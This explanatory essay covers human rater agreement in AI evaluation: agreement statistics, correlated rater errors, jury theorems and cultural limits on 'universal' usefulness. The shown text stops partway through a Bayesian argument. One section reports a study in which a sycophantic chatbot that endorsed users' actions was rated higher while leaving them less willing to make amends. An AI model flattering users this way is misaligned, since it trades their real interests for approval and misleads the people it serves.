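# Diversity of evaluators in AI evaluation: does rater agreement show universal usefulness or a shared culture?

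## How human ratings are used to evaluate AI systems

Developers and researchers often evaluate an AI system by asking people, called raters (or "annotators" in much of the literature), to judge its output. Each thing they judge, such as an answer or a conversation, is an item, and the raters whose judgements go into one evaluation make up a panel. When several raters judge the same items, developers and researchers can measure how much the raters agree, and they commonly take high agreement as a sign that the judgements are right. But raters can also agree because they share a country, a profession or a set of instructions, or because they make the same mistake.

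Suppose an American company asks five American raters to check its assistant's reply to a user who writes about suicide. The reply is warm, urges the user to seek help at once and gives 988, the number of the US crisis line. All five raters approve, and their judgment is right for American users. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, a content analysis of chatbot replies, has a separate row for whether each chatbot mentioned 988. But the same reply would give a user in Poland a number that does not reach a Polish crisis line.

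Researchers in Wrocław sent 29 chatbots increasingly alarming messages modelled on a clinical scale of suicide risk, as Wrocław Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for services in another country, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Even after being told the country, only slightly more than half of the apps gave the correct local number, one of the researchers told Science in Poland for *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*. Adding more Americans to a hypothetical panel of American raters would do little to expose this fault unless one of them happened to think about users abroad.

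### Where ratings enter, and who gives them

The simplest kind of rating is a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), two experts labelled 600 model responses for safety, responsibility and credibility, and a response passed on a criterion only if both experts passed it. Other safety panels are far larger. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled for safety by 104 raters.

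In many evaluations, raters instead see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The MultiPref data set, which *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed, contains 10,461 such comparisons among six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each one. Developers use such choices to rank models on leaderboards and to train reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and then guide a chatbot's training.

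When a system is graded with a rubric, people decide what counts as a good answer before the system has answered anything. HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health chatbots, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of criteria from physicians. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, and an automated grader awards the full weight if the answer meets the criterion and nothing if it does not. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) ran HealthBench questions through a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. Asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, the chatbot replied that India has no prohibition and suggested a shawl for privacy. The grader marked this wrong because the criterion required a mention of US legal protections. Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot recommended rohu and katla, which are common in India, and lost marks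 because the rubric called for a list from the American market.

Dey and colleagues call the study preliminary, and the two reviewers who defended the chatbot's answers were co-authors. Their breastfeeding example is hard to dispute, but some of the others are weaker. In one, a woman described crying every day two weeks after giving birth, and the chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, along with consulting a doctor. It is not obvious that local custom excuses the low score.

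Human ratings also serve as reference labels for AI judges, AI models that do the rating themselves. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical procedure that needs only a modest set of human-labelled examples to justify using a model to label the rest. A few people's ratings can therefore be used to justify relying on many thousands of automated ones.

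Contractors do much of the rating, applying a company's written policies. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) notes that Google has thousands of "quality raters" and OpenAI has "AI trainers". According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors for OpenAI, and several were reportedly dismissed for having AI tools do the work. Crowd workers do small paid tasks through online platforms. Specialists such as doctors and lawyers judge material that lay people cannot, and volunteers vote on public comparison sites such as the one formerly called Chatbot Arena.

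*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of human evaluation in academic research on long-form text generation, found that studies usually use only three raters. Of the papers that describe their raters at all, half recruited domain experts, 31 percent recruited students, and 13 percent had their own authors rate the output. Only 46 percent of all the papers report any measure of agreement between raters.

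### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which raters gave the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate. If nearly every answer is acceptable, two raters who accept almost everything will agree almost always, even if neither reads a word. Chance-corrected measures try to subtract the agreement that such habits would produce. The usual one for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines as

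κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Take two raters who each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 answers, so Pₒ is 0.90. Each accepts 90 percent of the answers. If they chose which ones at random, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which means the raters reached about 44 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

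If the same raters still disagreed on ten answers but accepted 45 together and rejected 45 together, chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Statisticians call this sensitivity to lopsided labels the kappa paradox, and James lists alternatives that are less affected by such labels. One of them, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the table above. An evaluator can therefore report 0.44 (kappa) or 0.88 (AC1) for the same data. The lower figure is arguably less misleading for safety work, where rejections are what matter, because both raters rejected only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected.

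Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the two raters gave 200 labels, 180 accepts and 20 rejects. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), about 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.100 / 0.181, or 0.447. Alpha and kappa differ here only in the third decimal, and James treats them as equivalent for two raters with no missing labels, but the gap grows if one rater accepts much more often than the other. Researchers choose alpha mostly for convenience. It handles any number of raters and items that some of them skipped, and on a five-point scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

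### Disagreement as error and as information

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of annotation practice in language research, distinguishes several ways to decide what to record when raters disagree, including a majority vote, a ruling by an expert or a third rater, discussion until the raters agree, and "soft labels", which keep the proportions of the vote. Most of these produce one answer per item and discard the disagreement. They follow the older of two traditions, which holds that each item has a correct label that raters sometimes miss.

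Dawid and Skene gave this view its standard mathematical form in 1979. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, set out the model: item *i* has one hidden true label *z*, and rater *j* reports a label with probabilities that depend only on *z* and on that rater's own pattern of errors. The probability of all the labels on an item is

Σ_z p(z) · Π_j p(y_ij | z)

The algorithm estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate how often each rater errs and in which direction, updates the labels using those error rates, and repeats until nothing changes. Reliable raters get more weight than careless ones, which improves on a plain majority vote. But the product in the formula assumes that raters err independently for a given true label. If they all make the same mistake, the algorithm will treat that mistake as the true label.

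*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) follows the tradition of treating high agreement between raters as evidence of quality. Three undergraduates from one Californian university gave 10,800 judgements of whether model answers were correct. The paper settles their few disagreements by majority vote and uses the result to validate an AI judge. This is sensible because the raters were comparing answers with a known solution. The same methods look less safe for questions of taste. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 writing experts scored AI-written texts, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.71, and the five who had agreed most with their colleagues then re-checked all the annotations for release. This selects the best judges if good judges of writing tend to agree, but otherwise it selects the most conventional ones.

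In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption that each example has one correct label. They drew on experiments in which crowd workers read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms. When a sentence plainly called antibiotics a treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence mentioned that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. Workers reasonably split between "treats" and "prevents" on this sentence because it only hints at a relation, and their disagreement accurately reflected that ambiguity.

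They also objected to longer instructions, the usual remedy for low agreement. One set of guidelines required annotators to assume that geographic relations are static, so they had to mark a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital as locating her there. Such rules raise agreement by making people record things they may not believe. An instruction to pass any reply that contains a crisis number would have the same effect on the American panel.

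Aroyo and Welty keep the whole distribution of votes rather than a single label, and compute a clarity score for each sentence. The score is 1 when every worker picks the same relation and falls to about 0.71 when they divide evenly between two. In their experiments, the distribution took 15 to 20 workers per sentence to settle, several times the size of the usual academic panel. Their method still flags workers as bad raters if they consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. It first excludes the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for receiving a confusing batch. But a conscientious rater who is the only person on the panel from some community could look much like a careless one.

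Later work supports the claim that disagreement among raters comes partly from the items they rate. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. AI judges matched the most common human label more often when the humans were less divided. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that AI models also disagree with one another most on the texts that divide people. Carelessness spread evenly across the items would not produce that pattern, but differences in difficulty would, and a difficult item can still have a right answer.

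Ratings also contain plenty of real error. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, and note that some workers choose labels to maximise their pay. Keeping every perspective also requires more ratings per item and more computing, makes it harder to decide which data to filter out, and raises disputes over whose perspectives to keep.

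The choice between the traditions should depend on the question raters are asked. If they disagree about whether a phone number connects to a crisis line in Poland, they need better information, because that question has one answer. Aroyo and Welty therefore go too far when they write that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". But two attentive people can disagree about whether a reply sounds caring or cold and both report their reactions correctly. Many items involve both kinds of question. A simple test is to give the same raters some of the same items again weeks later. Raters who reverse their answers are adding noise, while those who consistently give opposite answers probably do disagree.

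Agreement coefficients such as kappa and alpha cannot settle the matter because they "conflate ambiguity with unreliability", as Xu and Jurgens put it. Researchers interpret them according to their own tradition. The high agreement among the Californian students was treated as a sign of quality. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), three raters from each of four countries chose between pairs of chatbot answers. The paper takes uneven agreement as a sign of real differences in cultural judgement within countries, but with three raters and 50 examples per country, some of the unevenness could be noise.

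High agreement is also open to interpretation. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pairs still gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. This is limited evidence of a divide between experts and crowd workers, because unanimous pairs from the same population can also disagree. If three in four people prefer one answer, two random pairs that are each unanimous will choose opposite answers 18 percent of the time. But the results do show that agreement within one pair does not reliably predict another pair's judgment.

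James argues that agreement between raters establishes their consistency, but not whether they are measuring the right thing. Biased guidelines, time pressure, or a panel of experts with the same blind spots can all produce agreement. Contractors who paste their items into the same chatbot would presumably also agree closely. An agreement coefficient describes only the raters who took part and doesn't show why they agree.

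## What it means for an answer to be universally useful

A rater approves of an answer when they judge it to be good. A user benefits from an answer when they are better off with it than without it. Approval is worth collecting because it often accompanies benefit, but an answer can have one without the other.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

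These are stated intentions, and nobody established who was at fault in each conflict, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. A companion experiment with 804 people partly addresses this objection by using preset dilemmas in which voters on an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. In that experiment, flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 28 percent.

Raters may also fail to notice what matters in an answer. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares emotional support written in the style of a friend with support in the style of a therapist. The friend-style replies endorsed the user's conduct more often and offered a different view of the situation less often. Lay raters had trouble spotting the endorsement, and their helpfulness ratings did not reflect the difference.

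Approval may come from every relevant group of users or only from some, and the same is true of benefit. That gives four combinations:

| | Every group benefits | Not every group benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Every group approves** | A correct explanation of a drug interaction | Flattery that people like everywhere and that helps nobody |
| **Not every group approves** | An accurate but unwelcome warning | A condolence message whose tone suits one culture |

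Taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding in any country, so a clear explanation helps patients everywhere. A warning can also be useful to people who dislike it. If an answer says that an investment scheme promising 3 percent a week is almost certainly a fraud, raters from a community that respects the promoter may find it insulting, even though their own savings are at risk.

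With condolences, approval is much closer to benefit, because a message that the bereaved find comforting has largely achieved its purpose. According to Santa Clara Magazine's *The Heart of Compassion*, American sympathy cards tend to use lines such as "Memories will bring comfort", while a German card might read "Words will not lighten a heavy heart". In *What constitutes a compassionate response?* (Koopman-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues, 2021), 152 Americans and 315 Germans rated how comforting it would be to receive different cards. The Americans found positive content more comforting than the Germans did, and negative content less comforting.

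Extending such findings to other countries or other forms of sympathy is risky. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which Chinese participants, like Germans, pictured a compassionate face as one that mirrors the sufferer's distress. But *Taiwanese family members’ bereavement experience following an expected death* explains that Chinese speakers commonly offer sympathy with the phrase *jie ai*, urging the bereaved to restrain their grief. A developer who knew only the finding about faces might wrongly conclude that a Chinese condolence should dwell on the pain. A rater who had grown up with the phrase would probably catch the mistake.

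### Universal, local and average usefulness

Let B_g be the average benefit that an answer brings to the members of group *g*, compared with what they would have had otherwise. The answer is universally useful in a given deployment if

B_g > 0 for every relevant group *g*

and locally useful if B_g is positive for some of those groups but not for others. "Universal" therefore refers to the people a system serves. A Danish tax office's chatbot can give universally useful answers that are worthless to the rest of humanity.

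Average usefulness is a different quantity. It weights each group's benefit by its share of users, w_g, and adds up the results:

average usefulness = Σ_g w_g · B_g

If 90 percent of users gain 1 unit from an answer and the other 10 percent lose 5, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4. The answer looks like a success although it badly harms one user in ten. The average stays positive as long as each user in the smaller group loses less than 9 units. These figures could describe the reply with the American crisis line, if a tenth of the users lived abroad.

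To compute the average, an evaluator has to put everyone's gains and losses on one scale and decide, for example, whether a wrong crisis number is five times as bad as a right one is good. To test for universal usefulness, the evaluator needs only the sign of each B_g. This test is also much stricter, sometimes absurdly so. An explanation that teaches beginners a great deal but wastes ten seconds of each expert's time fails it. When an answer fails, the developer has reason to find out who loses and how much, but may still reasonably keep the answer.

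The choice of groups matters too, because B_g is an average and can hide harm to some members. But if an evaluator keeps dividing groups into smaller ones, almost any answer will fail for at least one of them. A sensible rule is to count a group as relevant when there is reason to expect the answer to affect its members differently, such as different laws, a different language or a medical condition.

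An answer can be useful to everyone without being everyone's first choice. If answer A gives one group 3 units of benefit and another group 1 unit, while answer B does the reverse, both answers are universally useful, but the groups will prefer different ones. Conversely, every group may prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether an answer is universally useful if raters only choose between pairs of answers.

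Raters can also agree because of the limited choice of answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. The paper argues that the usual ways of collecting preferences miss much of this human variety because the candidate answers are too alike. If every candidate follows the same convention, people from very different groups may pick the same winner because none of the candidates is what they wanted.

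### Four hard cases

Advice on how much notice a landlord must give may be right in Ontario and wrong in Scotland. It can therefore be universally useful in a service for Ontario tenants but not in one that also serves Scottish tenants. Naming the jurisdiction removes most of the danger, since Scottish tenants then know to look elsewhere, but they still don't have an answer. Translation doesn't help either, because a question about American law is still about American law in another language. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of translating MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, including American law and accounting, and treating the result as a global test.

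Blunt feedback on an essay can help a student who dislikes it. A student who is told that the argument fails halfway through may resent the comment but rewrite the essay and improve it. If another student reads the same comment and gives up, its accuracy doesn't help them. How people take bluntness depends partly on what they are used to from teachers, so tone can change how much feedback helps them as well as how much they like it. An evaluator who dismisses complaints about tone as mere preference may therefore miss that the feedback is less useful to some people.

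Religious refusals are harder to judge. A cooking assistant might refuse to suggest recipes containing wine because the religion of many of its users forbids alcohol. This may suit nearly everyone in an app built for observant Muslims, but in a general app other users lose recipes and gain nothing. When a Muslim user asks for such a recipe anyway, the refusal harms this user if benefit means getting what one asked for, and may help if benefit means keeping to one's faith. The formula cannot settle this, because applying it already requires some account of what is good for a person. The most defensible default is probably the user's own considered standard. An evaluator who substitutes another standard risks presenting a shared convention as universal usefulness.

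Finally, suppose an answer gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine, and every rater approves it because none of them notices the error. The answer is still harmful, because B_g depends on what happens to the children. The case resembles flattery, except that raters would presumably withdraw their approval once told the right dose, while people may go on enjoying flattery after recognising it. Adding a pharmacist would improve this panel more than adding raters from ten more countries who don't know the dose.

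### Culture is more than nationality

In evaluation, culture means the standards, expectations and habits that people share because they belong to the same group, which need not be a nation. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) treats culture as a shared identity that may be based on place, ethnicity, disability, sexuality, profession or role, and notes that one person can have several such identities. The researchers asked blind and low-vision people in the UK how AI-generated images should show a guide cane, which helps its user detect obstacles. A sighted British rater shares a nationality with these participants but could easily approve an image of the wrong kind of cane.

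Nationality is still the usual proxy for culture. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers on culture in language technology and found that 36 percent used it. Nationality is convenient but captures only a small part of how people's values differ. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of four work-related values, such as how readily people accept unequal power, and found that about 80 percent of the variation lay within countries. Seven broad occupational groups accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer may have more in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. On some of the values, birth decade also separated people about as well as country did.

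That comparison applies only to the values in Geert Hofstede's much-criticised questionnaire framework. Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best grouping for language and customs. Some of the variation within countries must also come from personality or careless answering rather than culture. Even so, raters from one country can disagree a good deal about that country's own customs. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had people from ten countries judge AI-generated images of social life in their own country. Most of the raters had been born and raised there and still lived there. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 depending on the question.

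Online platforms have cultures too. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of voters on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Regulars presumably learn from one another what counts as bad behaviour, so their consensus may partly reflect the forum's conventions. Cheng and colleagues say that the human advice they compared with the models' advice, taken from Reddit and newspaper-style columnists, probably reflects American norms.

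Zhou and colleagues add that people create culture by interacting, and that one person can take on several cultural roles. A nurse may judge a chatbot's reply by the standards of the ward in the morning and by those of a gaming forum in the evening. Recording the nurse's age and country will not show which standards the nurse used for a given rating.

### Is helpfulness always bound to a culture?

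Psychologists have had a similar argument about whether their findings apply to people in general. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reported that 96 percent of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12 percent of the world's population. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West. They called these subjects WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) and found that they were often outliers in areas ranging from visual perception to ideas of fairness.

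Henrich and colleagues argued that generalising from a narrow sample is reasonable if there is good evidence that people vary little in the matter, or if the sample sits near the middle of the human range. An evaluator with a panel from one country needs the same kind of evidence before applying the panel's verdicts to everyone. Henrich and colleagues also expected people everywhere to share a great deal, but they objected that researchers who study only WEIRD people can't tell which traits are shared. In a reply titled *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggested that some differences in economic games arise because participants interpret the situation differently. Likewise, two groups of raters who disagree about whether an answer is "helpful" may have understood the word differently.

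*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the best case that helpfulness is always bound to a culture. Korean professionals often open an email to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather, a convention that tests built around English rarely check. Korean grammar also marks social rank, and one user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant reported feeling a bit offended when it switched to informal Korean. These examples show that apparently neutral tasks can have cultural requirements, but they do not rule out answers that help everyone. A chatbot that addresses a Korean programmer in the wrong register may annoy them, but the code it fixes will still run.

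Singh and colleagues provide some support for the opposite claim, that most helpfulness is common to everyone. Their annotators examined 2,850 MMLU questions and marked 28 percent as needing cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. The share was 68 percent in the humanities, but only about 3 percent in science, technology and mathematics, and zero in clinical knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) still uses these labels to select culture-neutral questions for its tests of 13 languages.

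These figures are a poor measure of how far usefulness varies between groups. They overstate the variation because more than half of the marked questions needed only geographic knowledge. People in Texas may be more likely to know the longest river in the United States, but the correct answer is the same in Nairobi. The figures also miss some variation, because multiple-choice questions don't test tone or whether the user can act on the answer. The advice to choose fish low in mercury during pregnancy applies everywhere, but the Mumbai chatbot's users needed the names of fish sold in Mumbai.

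Whether usefulness is universal or cultural depends on the task. Arithmetic, debugging and drug interactions favour the universal view, because success depends on facts that don't change with the user. Condolences, emails to a boss and advice on family quarrels favour the cultural view, because the result depends largely on how other people react. Emotional support probably favours the cultural view too. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), people in the UK and the US reported greater benefits from AI support than people in five continental European countries, though these are perceptions and the groups may use rating scales differently. Legal and medical advice often combines general principles with local details, so a panel may need both a subject expert and a rater with local knowledge.

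Even cultural tasks have parts that an outsider can judge. The raters in *CULTURALFRAMES* found that images failed to meet expectations 44 percent of the time. In 68 percent of those failures, the image omitted or got wrong something the prompt explicitly requested, which an attentive foreigner could often have noticed. In 49 percent, the image failed on something the prompt left unsaid, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Raters unfamiliar with Hindu weddings could unanimously approve an image without the fire.

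## When agreement among raters is evidence of quality

If five doctors separately read a chatbot's answer about a medicine and all approve it, the simplest explanation is usually that the answer is sound. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on four premises:

1. Each rater judges this kind of item better than chance.
2. The raters make their errors independently.
3. The raters all answer the same question.
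4. What the raters look for is also what the users need.

### Judging better than chance

Raters often beat chance, even when differences in quality are subtle. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs designed to differ in quality and preferred the better one 66.9 percent of the time. Combining several judgements usually improves accuracy further. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed how undergraduates classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous, with specialists' labels as the reference. In most conditions, a majority vote of seven students produced fewer errors than a single student's judgement, even though the students shared a bias.

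The exception came when one type of cell was rare. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones, and majorities missed even more as the number of votes rose from one to seven. A student who called every cell healthy would have been right about 90 percent of the images, so raters can look accurate overall while doing worse than chance on the items that matter most. Dangerous answers are also rare in most samples of chatbot output, so safety panels may well have the same weakness. In a later field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced the misses by showing cancerous cells in half of the feedback images and by asking for probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels.

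### Condorcet's theorem and independent errors

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number *k* of voters, the majority is right with probability

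Σ_{m > k/2} C(k, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to pick *m* voters out of *k*. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of nine 90 percent. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100 percent. The majority does better than its members because five of the nine would have to go wrong on the same item. The same arithmetic punishes incompetence. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right just 27 percent of the time.

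Raters usually work alone and can't see one another's answers, which is the best reason to think their errors are independent. Many errors do have causes that affect only one rater, such as a slip of the mouse or a skipped sentence, and a majority vote removes these very effectively. But working alone doesn't make errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never meet can still share evidence, a language, a method, or even a hot room, and that such common causes usually push their votes in the same direction.

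Raters always share at least one piece of evidence, the answer they are rating. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's answers rest on invented but convincing studies, and nobody on the panel has time to look them up. Even a thousand raters would approve most of the answers that cite invented studies.

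Some shared influences do much less harm than others. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a majority vote among very many raters fails only in situations that push their accuracy below 50 percent. If difficult items reduce each rater's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, the panel needs more votes, but a large enough one will still get those items right. An evaluator should therefore worry most about items that mislead the typical rater.

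Shared errors especially undermine the idea that a unanimous panel is almost certainly right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 14 are wrong is about 5 in 100 million. That chance rose to about 5 in 10,000 when the factors behind their answers had a correlation of 0.2, and to 1.5 in 100 when the correlation was 0.5.

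### The effective number of raters

Statisticians often describe shared error by the number of independent raters who would be as informative as the panel. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. The usual formula for that smaller number follows from the variance of an average.

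Suppose that *k* raters score an item, that each rater's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation *r*. The sum of their errors then contains *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² · [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With *n* independent raters, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of raters:

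n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten raters whose ratings correlate at *r* = 0.4 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2, independent raters. Adding raters raises this number toward a limit of 1/*r*, so a panel with that correlation can't be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent raters.

Now suppose the panel has two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.4 within each group and 0.1 between them. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 20 are within a group and 25 are between groups, so the mean correlation is (20 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.1) / 45, or about 0.23. The panel is then worth about 3.2 independent raters. Replacing half of the original panel with a second group therefore helps more than doubling the panel's size would, since 20 raters with a correlation of 0.4 are still worth only 2.3. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI judges, with correlations of 0.53 within model families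 and 0.34 between them, which made 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent ones.

For this calculation, *r* has to be the correlation between the raters' errors, and nobody can compute an error without a reference answer. The correlation between raw ratings won't do, because good raters should give similar ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of the item's true quality, a bias that all raters share about that item, and private noise, and that these three vary independently. Consider two hypothetical panels:

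| | Variance of true quality | Variance of shared bias | Variance of private noise | Correlation of ratings | Correlation of errors | Ten raters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| Panel B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.7 |

Panel A's raters agree mostly because they recognise quality, while panel B's agree mostly because they share a bias. But the raw ratings are equally correlated in both panels, and an evaluator who sees only the ratings cannot tell the panels apart.

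Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula mainly to AI judges but also to people. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. This is fairly good news for human panels, but the reference answer was the majority label from 100 annotators, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels from the pooled votes, as if annotators were interchangeable, so the estimate can't show whether people with the same background tend to err together.

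The effective number describes the precision of an average, but it doesn't fully determine how often a majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) explains that correlations between pairs don't determine how often three voters are all correct. Take three raters who are each right 70 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. If two are never wrong without the third, all three are wrong on about 17 percent of the items and the majority is right on the other 83 percent, compared with 78 percent for independent raters. But if errors usually come from exactly two raters at a time, the majority can be right as little as 57 percent of the time. When the panel decides by vote and reference answers are available, measuring the majority's accuracy directly is better.

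### The same question, and the users' question

Evaluators can get raters to answer the same question by writing a rubric, training them on examples, and asking about one property at a time. But if the question is "Which answer is better?", one rater may still look for accuracy and another for warmth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about presidential elections, where it is unclear whether voters should pick the candidate who best serves the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. Condorcet's theorem can't be applied until someone decides what would make a vote correct.

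Matching scores can hide such differences. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave different explanations even when they all gave the same score. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded whether raters chose an answer because it was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. The association between these reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so it remains unclear whether the two are linked.

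A shared verdict can sometimes be more convincing when raters reach it for different reasons. If a pharmacist approves an answer because the dose is right and a parent approves it because the instructions are clear, together they have checked more than either could alone. But if four raters approve an answer for its tone and only a fifth checked the dose, just one of the five approvals is evidence that the answer is accurate. Asking raters for their reasons is an easy way to tell these cases apart.

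Even raters who all judge answers by the same clear question may not be asking the question users ask. The main reason to expect that they are is that raters are people too, and often use chatbots themselves. In PRISM, a public collection of conversations and ratings, participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers they received. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings from 1,396 participants. The ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the accompanying survey of preferences did not mention. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale.

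Users of a Chinese AI assistant, by contrast, seem to have wanted shorter answers. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built a test from logged conversations, treating signals such as dislikes and complaints as evidence of a bad experience. Wordiness was the most common failure. But the answers in this test were much longer, averaging around 800 Chinese characters, or perhaps 500 words in English, compared with a median of 57 words in PRISM. More detail may help people when an answer has 40 words, but it wastes their time when the answer already has 400. A preference measured on one kind of answer may therefore not carry over to a deployment with another.

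### How much a unanimous verdict should change one's mind

Unanimity is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an answer is universally useful or only liked locally. Bayes' theorem gives

odds after the vote = odds before × P(unanimous | universally useful) / P(unanimous | only locally liked)

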